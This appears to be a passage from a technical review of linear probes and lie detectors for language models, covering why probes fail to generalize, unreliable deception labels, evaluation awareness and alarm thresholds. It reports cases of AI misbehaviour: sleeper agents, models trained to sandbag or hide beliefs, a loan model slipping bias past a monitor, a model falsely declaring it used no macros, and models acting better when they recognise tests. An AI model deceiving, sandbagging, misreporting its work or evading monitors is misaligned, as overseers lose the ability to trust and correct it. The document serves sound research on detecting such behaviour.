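### Training data that vary too little

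If a property unrelated to the label hardly varies in the training data, training does little to make the probe insensitive to it, and the probe may fail when the property changes. The typical sign of this failure is that the probe's score drops when the tester changes only that property, but a new probe trained in the new context works.

Writing style had this effect in Kumar's study, where the original training answers had no special style. Kumar suggests that the probes learned small differences in wording between honest and dishonest answers, which a style instruction then overrides. Larger models follow such instructions more faithfully. Consistent with this, the average AUROC over eight styles fell from 0.759 in the 4B model to 0.609 in the 12B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. The 1B model scored lower than the 4B model, at 0.652, perhaps because it followed the style instructions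 poorly and the differences between its honest and dishonest training answers were also less robust.

Adding answers in pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on four other styles to about 0.98 in both the 4B and 27B models. In the 27B model, most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and the added styles contributed only about 0.06. They helped most with sarcasm, where AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. AUROC on childlike answers was already 1.000.

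Varying the style did not separate lying from being told to lie, because the instruction still matched the label in every style. A probe can therefore work on new styles and still fail when a model lies without an instruction. To separate the two, the training data would also need to include both true and false answers to the same kind of prompt, as it did for the probes that performed best in von Klinski and colleagues' persona tests.

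### Directions that matter only in the new context

A probe trained on thousands of coordinates gives most of them at least a small weight. Coordinates that barely vary in the training data have little effect on the probe's output there, but if they vary more in a new context, their effect can outweigh the concept's.

Suppose truth moves a probe's score up or down by 1, and the probe also gives some weight to 100 irrelevant directions. In the new context, each of these directions adds independent random variation to the score with a standard deviation of 0.3, so their combined standard deviation is √100 × 0.3 = 3. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the AUROC is about 0.68. Removing 90 of the directions would reduce the standard deviation to 0.95 and raise the AUROC to about 0.93, but it is difficult to know which ones to remove.

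Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the directions worth keeping. They took a role-play deception dataset, ran it through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and computed the 100 principal components along which the activations varied most. They then trained probes on different subsets of these components, always with role-play labels, and tested them on other kinds of deception:

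| Components used by the probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| None selected; full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model without test data | 0.881 | 0.662 |

For the second row, a search repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset, stopping after about 15 components. The scores come from other examples in the same dataset, so they show that a good subset of components exists, but not that someone building a probe could find it for a context without labels.

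For the third row, a language model compared the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed and rated how well that difference would carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice. Keeping only these recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

Simpler rules for choosing components did not work reliably. Keeping the components with the most variance did much worse than the search on both datasets. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as the full activations. Even choosing the components that best separated the test classes gave a below-chance AUROC on sandbagging, because the probe's weights still came from role-play data. The study covers one model and one training dataset, and used the layer that had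 transferred best in earlier work by Ying and colleagues.

A related check is to measure how much of the variation in the activations the concept accounts for. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a simulation to compare a network trained to represent two variables with one that had random weights. At a width of 1,024 units, linear probes could read the variables almost perfectly from both networks, but the variables accounted for 99% of the variance in the trained network and about 20% in the random one. In small and medium-sized networks, probes on the random network also extrapolated less well. So a high probe score doesn't measure how much other variation could interfere.

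### Persona coordinates

Another way to choose directions is to take them from characters that the model can play. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built such directions for Llama 3.2-3B in four steps:

1. Ask the model to answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and an ordinary assistant.
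2. Average the activations at one layer over each character's answers, which gives one vector per character.
3. Compute the principal components of these vectors. The first clearly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones.
4. Replace each activation in an ordinary labelled dataset with its values on the first few components, and train a probe on those.

The reasoning is that a difference shared by many characters is less likely to depend on the topic or format of one dataset. The method needs no labels from the new context.

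They tested it on five deception datasets and, with a second set of characters, on five sycophancy datasets. The new probes raised AUROC for most pairs of different training and test datasets, especially where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. AUROC fell for some pairs where ordinary probes already worked well, and for some tests on the training dataset. Combining components from the deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved transfer between the two behaviours.

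The evidence is limited. The test sets had between 22 and 201 examples, and the only other model tested was Llama 3-8B. The paper describes probes on the first three components, but labels its main results as coming from the first component for deception and the third for sycophancy. If these components were chosen using the test scores, the improvement may be smaller on other datasets.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

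A probe can also fail on a new combination of familiar concepts. This can happen when a model represents more concepts than its activations have coordinates.

Suppose a model represents three properties of a customer's message with only two coordinates. Anger adds (1, 0), billing adds (0, 1) and sarcasm adds (−1, −1). The training messages are all about billing, with angry ones at (1, 1) and sarcastic ones at (−1, 0). A difference-in-means probe for anger therefore has direction (2, 1) and a threshold of 0.5. Angry messages score 3 and sarcastic ones score −2, so the probe makes no mistakes on the training data.

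A message that is both angry and sarcastic lies at (0, −1) and scores −1, so the probe misses the anger. A calm message about billing, at (0, 1), scores 1 and triggers a false alarm. Yet each activation still corresponds to exactly one combination of properties, provided that each property present adds some positive amount of its vector and at most two are present.

In this small example, training on the missing combinations would help, because the weights (1, −0.5) with a threshold of 0 correctly classify all the single properties and pairs at these strengths. With many concepts, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a non-linear method would need about 920 coordinates to recover them and a linear one about 20,000. Many language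 models have about 4,000. Both estimates come from formulas that leave out constant factors, so they are rough.

*Sparse coding* is an alternative to a sparse autoencoder. For each activation, it runs a separate search through a dictionary of concept directions to find a small set that adds up to that activation. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a fixed encoder, which it learned from the combinations of concepts in its training data.

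These methods were tested on artificial data, with some combinations of concepts held out from training. Sparse coding with the correct dictionary was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations. When it had to learn the dictionary and there were at most 500 concepts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned poor dictionaries and did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat the probe at any size.

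Barin-Pacela and colleagues have changed their explanation of why sparse autoencoders fail. The abstract of the conference version attributes the failure mainly to the fixed encoder and reports that a separate search helps even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. The full text attributes the failure to the dictionary and reports that replacing the encoder does not close the gap.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding was right 95.8% of the time and linear probes 95.6%, averaged over eight datasets. But these tests did not hold out any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does this for concepts in ordinary language. Some evidence comes from images. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tested probes for properties such as shape, size and colour on unseen combinations.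 The probes did better in models whose activations were closer to a sum of one part per property.

Someone building a language-model probe can list which properties occurred together in the probe's training data. If the probe fails only on one combination missing from that data, the builder can add examples of it and then test the probe on a different missing combination.

### Representations that change during a conversation

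A probe that works at the start of a conversation may give reversed results a few turns later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, so a negative result means the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

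They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's ranking reversed too. This looks like aliasing between the correct answer and the answer that the conversation calls for. Adding opposite-day prompts to the training data fixed it.

The repaired probe then failed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe still ranked answers to general questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

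| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the probe's ranking switched back and forth with the role. Clearly fictional stories about similar subjects had much less effect. The reversals also occurred when the team replayed conversations that Gemma had not written. They were weaker in the 12B model and mostly absent in the 4B model.

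Whether the probe has failed depends on what it is for. It may correctly track what the model treats as true in its current role, but someone who uses it to catch false claims would get the wrong answer. The same problem affects steering. A direction that made the model say "yes" more often in an empty conversation made it say "no" more often after the conversation about chakras.

No complete repair is known. When a user told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to review the conversation, the model criticised its earlier replies. This moved the scores on chakra questions only part of the way back to the correct ranking. A monitor could copy a claim into an empty conversation, where the probe worked, and score it there, but that score would show how the model represents the claim outside its role, not during the conversation. Testers should at least check the probe after several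 turns, using questions about the conversation's topic, because a test with general questions would have missed the reversal.

### Scores that all shift together

The simplest failure leaves the ranking intact. If a new context adds the same vector c to every activation, the score becomes

w·(x + c) = w·x + w·c

The extra w·c shifts every example's score by the same amount, so only the threshold is wrong. In the consciousness conversation, for example, the scores of both right and wrong answers fell, in addition to the reversal.

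Recalibration means choosing a new threshold from labelled examples in the new context without changing the probe's weights. Without labels, a builder might subtract the average score in the new context, but this works only if the share of positive examples is about the same as before. The toy probe gave its four true training statements scores of 20, 12, 20 and 12. If a new context contained only statements like these, subtracting their average of 16 would put half of them below the threshold of 0, misclassifying them as false.

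Recalibration cannot fix a probe that ranks examples in reverse or at random. A threshold chosen from only a few examples can look good by chance, so the builder needs to measure its error rates on other examples.

### From symptom to next test

The first step is to compute the AUROC separately for each context, since an average can hide a reversal.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
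| AUROC well below 0.5 | Aliasing, or a change during the conversation | Use examples where the intended concept and its likely alias have different labels. Check the model's own answers at the same turn. |
| AUROC near 0.5, but a new local probe works | Training data that vary too little, or irrelevant directions | Change one property at a time. Then try components chosen without test labels. |
| AUROC near 0.5, and a new local probe also fails | The concept is not linearly readable there, or the labels are poor | Try other layers and tokens, and check a sample of labels by hand. |
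| Good AUROC but poor accuracy | All the scores have shifted | Choose a new threshold on some examples and test it on others. |
| One bad context among several good ones | A missing combination, or an alias that breaks only there | List which properties occurred together in training, add the missing combination and test on a different one. |

These causes can occur together, and a repair may fix only one of them. Jayabahu's mixed training and Yoo and Skapars' label-guided search both used labels from the test contexts, so those repairs still need to be tested in new contexts. Any layer, sign or number of components chosen by its test score also needs to be tested in new contexts.

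## Testing a probe for a concept that has no answer key

A test of a deception probe needs examples in which a model was certainly deceiving someone and examples in which it certainly was not. Nobody has such a set for strategic deception, because the right label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. Researchers instead test the probe on a related concept with more reliable labels, such as knowingly false statements, or they change something that should increase or decrease deception and check whether the probe's score changes in the same direction.

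### How wrong labels mislead

Wrong labels can make a bad probe look better than a good one. Suppose a dataset has 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive", all containing a false statement, and 100 labelled "honest", none containing one. In 20 of the "deceptive" transcripts, the model was playing a role the user had asked for. A perfect probe for deceptive intent would score the other 80 above all the honest transcripts but could not separate these 20 from the honest ones, so its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A probe that merely detected false statements would have an AUROC of 1.

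Smith and colleagues examined the datasets for testing deception detectors and found three reasons to doubt the labels: the behaviour may be a reflex, the model may be playing a role, and the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

### Reflex or strategy

Strategic deception involves a plan that depends on what the target will believe, as when a poker player bluffs. A stick insect misleads predators by looking like a twig, and an opossum by playing dead when threatened, but neither has a plan. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably closer to the opossum, since nothing in its training required it to consider what Alice believes.

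Other models are harder to classify. One model, trained to summarise loan applications, was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned to hide its bias or picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way.

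One way to tell deception from habit is to change what the target of the deception knows. Suppose a dog has learned to whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, because this gets it into the garden to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Testers can do the same with a language model by editing its prompt, but they need many variations to settle a single case.

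The same doubt applies to some of the most encouraging results. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes worked well on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Anthropic built the probes from generic pairs of texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is doing something dangerous. If a sleeper agent merely reacts to its trigger, this result shows only that probes can detect an automatic reaction.

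### Roleplay or intent

Most chat models rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages it. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which would count as dishonest under MASK. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. The model seems to have been writing fiction about a character who lies, which is different from lying to the user.

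Smith and colleagues then asked several models whether they would expect to see such system prompts in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B found most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher. However, the questions themselves invite suspicion, so the answers don't show that the models had noticed anything odd while playing the part.

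### Prompts that change what a model believes

Many datasets establish a model's belief in a neutral conversation and label any later contradiction as a lie, which assumes that the belief hasn't changed. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by giving Gemini a system prompt that described it as Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which looks like a lie about its identity.

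They then told the model that it could stop roleplaying and asked it to describe itself. With MASK's personas, the model almost always gave its real identity. But Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen until it was given convincing evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim once told it could stop roleplaying. Smith and colleagues conclude that the version without "Pretend" probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its claim was sincere.

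Obedience is still a possible explanation, because the plain prompt never mentioned a role and the model may not have taken the permission to stop roleplaying as applying to it. Lampinen and colleagues studied long conversations in which a truth probe reversed as the model took on a role, and those results are ambiguous in the same way.

### What it takes to attribute a belief

Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. People often attribute beliefs to software. A programmer might say that a coding assistant "thinks" the project uses one package manager when the project uses another, correct the prompt, and see the error disappear.

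Such explanations link beliefs, desires and actions, and anyone who knows two of these can often infer the third. We know that a dog wants food, so if it takes a sausage only when the kitchen is empty, we can infer that it believes nobody is watching. With language models, the inference is weaker for three reasons:

- Their beliefs change with the context far more than an animal's do.
- It is unclear what they want, if anything.
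- In a conversation, their only actions are statements. When two statements conflict, there is no separate action to show which one the model believes.

Even perfect labels would not guarantee that a probe can work. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that a concept which describes behaviour well need not correspond to any one thing inside the system. Some models do have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers refusal. But someone playing against a chess program that searches through possible moves can usefully say the program knows one move is better than another, even though that knowledge comes from the whole search and no single variable contains it. If deception in language models is like the chess program's knowledge, a probe trained on some deceptive transcripts may find nothing that carries over to others.

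### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They regard all of them as useful and none as sufficient.

One is to detect known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception. An evaluator could also use a detector for them in an interrogation, questioning the model after each test about what it had done and running the detector on the answers. But the same three doubts apply. The model with the Alice trigger may have learned that the wrong answer is the right one for Alice, it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as false, and the tester still has to know what the model believed at that moment. The detector would also miss cases where a model misleads someone using only true statements, unless later questions forced the model to lie.

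A second workaround takes labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. If the model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. This works for current models because they struggle to deceive in complicated ways without writing out their reasoning. However, any deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest". A probe tested on such data may have learned only to recognise written reasoning about deception, and the test could not show this. Future models may also reason more within their activations or write their reasoning in a form that monitors can't read.

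The third is to fine-tune a chosen belief into the model and train it to say the opposite. One technique is to train the model on invented documents that treat the belief as fact. But the tester then has to check that the model has adopted the belief, using the same tests as for any other belief, and models often don't adopt implausible ones. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, asking about it is useless, so the tester needs a belief that affects other behaviour, as in the models that deny knowing the user's gender but answer as if they knew it.

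Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to lie or conceal something and found only limited evidence of the underlying belief in most of them. Confessions were also unreliable, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which nobody had trained to have a hidden goal, falsely admitted to hidden goals, concealment or gaming evaluations on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

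They therefore trained 13 models of their own, which reason openly about a hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their replies. To check that the models had not just learned to write such reasoning, they used new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. The models with a secret about the user's gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of these tasks. The model that deliberately failed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

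This is the most careful attempt so far, but it has a built-in bias. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, the tester must detect the lie by some other means, so the test set can include only lies that are detectable somewhere. Here the evidence came from the chain of thought, and the only detector that still worked well was a language model that read the chain of thought (balanced accuracy 0.82).

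A fourth option is to study behaviour that nobody planted, especially in agents that edit files or run programs, since their actions can contradict their words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable to its script declaring that it had used none. It is unclear why the model did this. It may have meant to fool whoever graded the script, or training may have rewarded such declarations until they became automatic.

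Marks, Nanda and colleagues (2026) use Chinese open-weight models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, which indicates that they have the knowledge. This makes "the model knows better" a reasonable label, but it doesn't show whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or repeating a trained response.

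The last workaround is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. It might, but Smith and colleagues object that nobody could tell, because checking would require the missing examples. A developer would also need evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's alarm. Results on simpler lies are not very encouraging. Hopkins and colleagues tested fine-tuned detectors on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, and the detectors barely beat a model that had only been prompted.

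### Reasons for optimism

Some researchers think the first workaround, known falsehoods, is good enough to make progress. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. They collect separate evidence of that belief for each of five test settings.

In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions, such as which tool captures WiFi passwords. The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but incorrectly when the user said they wanted to break into a neighbour's network, so the wrong answers are hard to explain as ignorance.

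The evidence is weaker for a model trained to fail at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. It normally gives wrong answers, so it might believe them. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing the model its own solutions, still without the password, and asking whether they contained false statements. Its judgements had an AUROC of 0.87. When they had the model write the user's next message, it admitted an error there after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the right ones. Training the model to be honest in general, with no help on these problems, also improved its answers. They call this evidence significant but not definitive.

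Asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82 over the five settings. Using a version of the model with extra honesty training as the judge raised this to 0.88. Probes trained on true and false statements did worse than simple prompting.

Readers of Angelou and Smith's post made a similar case in the comments. One argued that a belief such as "Paris is the capital of France" seems to have a simple counterpart in the network, so a detector could compare the model's beliefs with its output. The commenter reasoned that if this caught every intentional lie, it would also catch strategic deception. Smith replied that what holds for stored facts may not hold for a judgement such as "this safeguard is adequate". He added that a model might produce whatever the listener wants to hear, whether or not it is true, which would not be an intentional lie. Another commenter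 thought that partial solutions would have great practical value even if the general problem remained unsolved.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for detectors that these arguments tend to mix. The weaker hope is that a detector can be one of several tools in an audit, where it may respond to general misbehaviour as well as lying. The stronger hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, even when the model is uncooperative. They consider the weaker hope plausible. Among the 31 models they prompted to lie, all four of their detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. They think current methods cannot fulfil the stronger hope, because every detector that did not read the chain of thought lost much of its accuracy on the models they had trained to lie.

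### A contest whose lies a judge could check

Testing on known falsehoods has a further weakness, because a well-informed reader can catch a false statement without knowing what the model believes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, encountered this problem in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. Nineteen teams built detectors for three families of open models. To label the replies, the organisers asked each model the same question several times without any pressure to lie and took a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a reply that contradicted this belief as a lie.

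EleutherAI's best method without access to activations used a small language model as a judge. The judge answered the question from its own knowledge, listed the factual claims in the reply, and then decided whether the reply was honest. Its average AUROC was 0.926. Adding signals from inside the tested model, including a probe the team used only in certain cases, raised the average to 0.945. These scores come from the contest's validation leaderboard. The team could not see the leaderboard's data but could submit repeatedly and adjust its method based on the results.

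EleutherAI thinks the gap was small partly because the lies often rested on facts that a judge could check without understanding goals or intent. A probe would be most valuable where the judge knows less than the model, which the contest mostly did not test. The contest also left out deception by omission or slanted reporting, which may matter more when agents work on long tasks. But its definition of deception was too broad in one respect. A benchmark that uses the same definition counts a reply as deceptive even if it first says Ankara is in Turkey and announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise" before placing the city in Luxembourg.

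A follow-up experiment shows how well a judge can detect lies using its own knowledge. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. One small judge's own ability to answer each question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of 0.82. Language models learn from similar text, so they tend to answer the same questions correctly.

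A probe could get a good score in the same way, by detecting whether a question is about something well known. To prevent this, a tester can compare lies and honest replies only within groups of questions that are equally easy for the judge. EleutherAI did this for the judges, and no significant difference remained.

After the contest, the team ran five of the probes on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but ranked deceptive replies significantly below honest ones on at least one other.

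### Testing by prediction

Even if no one can say how much of a concept is present, a tester may know what would increase or reduce it. The tester can change that one thing and check whether the probe's score moves in the predicted direction. This requires assuming which way the concept will change, but not labeling individual examples.

The choice of changes matters, because other concepts often predict the same movement. Suppose a model is selling a used car. Its files say that the car has been in an accident, and it tells the buyer that there was none. A tester could change the conversation in three ways:

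| Change | Intent to deceive | Known falsehood | Topic of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files say there was no accident, and the reply stays the same | Falls | Falls | No change |
| The buyer has asked for one false claim about the car, as a game | Falls | No change | No change |
| The model avoids the question and praises the car's clean inspection record | No change | Falls | Falls |

The first change separates a deception probe from one that tracks the topic, but a probe for known falsehoods would also pass. Distinguishing intent from falsehood requires the second and third changes. A tester who tried only the first might report that the deception probe "moves as predicted" and be wrong about what it measures.

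The assumption about direction can also be wrong. The model may praise the inspection record because it rates the record as more relevant, rather than to hide something. Several different changes therefore make a better test than many versions of one, because they are unlikely to all fail for the same reason.

Smith and colleagues propose games as another test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying helps a player win, and one of them gets the lie detector. Without a useful detector, each should win half the time, so a higher win rate for that player is evidence that the detector works. The detector could still help by picking up something specific to the game rather than lying. In Werewolf, where a few players secretly play the villains, it might recognise who has the werewolf's role. Testing it on related games would reveal this.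 A practical obstacle is that current models may struggle to lie well without writing out their plans first.

### Awareness of being tested

The most developed example of testing by prediction concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the result misleading. Sometimes the model mentions the test in its reasoning, but it could also recognise the test without mentioning it, and then no observable fact establishes whether it did.

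Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They used their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and they flagged the transcript if at least one did. Two team members graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge 97% of the time. A separate judge checked the transcript itself for explicit mentions of a test.

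They predicted that the NLA would flag more transcripts from evaluations than from real use, more when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and fewer when they made the prompts more realistic.

The comparison with real use covered 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its capabilities. For real use, the team used coding sessions from inside Anthropic and conversations with users. They included some conversations that filters had flagged as harmful, because alignment tests often contain similar material. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations. The team therefore treated a rate of about 5% as noise. The NLA's flag rate exceeded that on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

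The noise level is uncertain, since 2 flagged transcripts out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14% for the true rate. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary coding sessions.

For the steering test, the team took the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matching ordinary prompt. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector at every layer while the model worked on six evaluations. In all six, adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered that share, even where the model never mentioned a test. If the readings were unrelated to the steering, the three conditions (vector subtracted, no steering, vector added) would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six for each evaluation, and in all six evaluations with probability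 1/6⁶, or about 1 in 47,000.

For the last test, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For instance, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory and wanted help with the measurements. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. Several differences were within the noise, partly because some evaluations had few flagged transcripts before the rewrite.

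### The blackmail exception

The exception was an evaluation that tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation in which the model openly mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts. The NLA also flagged fewer transcripts here than the judge that read the text.

Sampling explains part of this. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the remark about a test was short. If the remark fills 20 of 3,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it about 71% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right beside the remark, so sampling more tokens would not fully solve the problem. The model may still have recognised the test when the NLA's descriptions don't mention one.

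The share of flagged transcripts also depends on the NLA's error rate and the number of descriptions per transcript. Suppose the NLA wrongly mentions a test in one of every 1,000 descriptions. With 50 descriptions per transcript, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of transcripts by mistake, and with 100 descriptions, 9.5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat their measure as relative. It can show that one version of an evaluation arouses more suspicion than another, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested in 20% of transcripts.

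### Rival explanations for the same pattern

The most serious alternative explanation is that the model's activations represent a question's resemblance to a benchmark, not awareness of being tested. The model was trained on many published exam questions, so its activations may encode that a question looks like one from a chemistry benchmark without encoding that the model is being tested. That would also produce more flagged transcripts on evaluations and fewer after the prompts became more realistic. The NLA sometimes named the benchmark that a question came from. The judge's instructions were meant to exclude descriptions that only mention a task's format or subject, but naming a benchmark counted as awareness.

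Another possible explanation is that the NLA responds to testing as a topic. This accounts for the two coding transcripts about designing evaluations. It could also account for the steering result, because the vector came from a prompt that talked about testing. The team added this vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described the added vector. The steering result is a useful check that the NLA can report such a signal, but it is weaker evidence of what the model represents without steering. The low rate on conversations flagged as harmful helps rule out a different explanation, that the NLA reacts to harmful content.

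The NLA could also recover the nearby text from the activation and infer that it looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than when a model answers a follow-up question, because the model can then reread the whole conversation and draw new conclusions, whereas the NLA receives only one activation at a time. One could check this by giving a language model only the text near each token and seeing whether its descriptions follow the same three predictions.

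New test cases could separate awareness from resemblance. In one, a student pastes an exam question in its original format and asks for help with homework, which keeps the resemblance but gives the model a reason to think the request is real. In another, an ordinary conversation contains one clear clue that it is staged, such as an email address at a company that sells AI tests. A readout of awareness should fall in the first case and rise in the second, while a readout of resemblance should hardly change in either.

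Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports only the claim that the NLA picks up something that varies with how test-like a situation is, often when the model's output doesn't mention this. That is enough to compare two drafts of an evaluation and choose the one that arouses less suspicion, but not to certify that a model behaved well because it was honest rather than because it had recognised the test.

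### Whether success on known-answer cases carries over

The same NLA also passed tests with known answers, such as reporting a rhyme the model had planned or a result it had computed before calling a tool. These successes make it more plausible that the NLA can read what a model has not written. They don't show how often it is right about a model's beliefs, because the team measured the NLA's rate of false claims only for statements about the input text.

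Direct evidence suggests that a lie detector that works in one setting may not work in another. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe did well on trivia lies but much worse on models trained to conceal something, even though those models' beliefs had also been verified. The gap could be larger for strategic deception that nobody planted, and no one could measure it. Anthropic left open whether its success with sleeper agents would extend to deception that arises naturally.

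Known-answer cases are also easier than the cases that matter. A case has a known answer only if the model revealed its belief in a neutral answer, a chain of thought or an action, so these cases leave out any model that hid its belief everywhere.

Failure on a known-answer test is more informative than success. If a probe can't detect when a model contradicts its own well-verified knowledge, there is little reason to trust it to detect subtler deception. A probe that passes should be tested on harder cases with known answers, moving from prompted lies to trained ones and then to falsehoods that ordinary training produced, such as those of the censored Qwen3 models. If its accuracy falls at each step, a tester should expect it to fall further on strategic deception.

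## Setting a threshold and keeping a deployed probe under test

A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as a monitor. Most of what monitors look for is rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. The threshold also has to suit the conversations the probe will monitor in deployment, and it can stop working when the developer updates the model.

### False alarms when positives are rare

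Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and detects 90 of those 100. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. Lower false positive rates give better results:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
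| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

AUROC does not show whether a probe can detect 90% of harmful conversations at such low false positive rates. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations, perhaps those between security professionals, score above every harmful one, and the rest score below. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold with a false positive rate under 2% detects nothing.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a similar gap in a test of whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao gave the agent ten attempts per task and set a threshold meant to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once.

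Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same is true of a monitor that checks every reply in a conversation, so if reviewers handle whole conversations, its builder should measure the false positive rate per conversation.

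### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A low false positive rate takes many harmless examples to establish. Suppose a builder sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. To be confident that at most a fraction α of new harmless examples will exceed it, with a chance δ of being wrong, the builder needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

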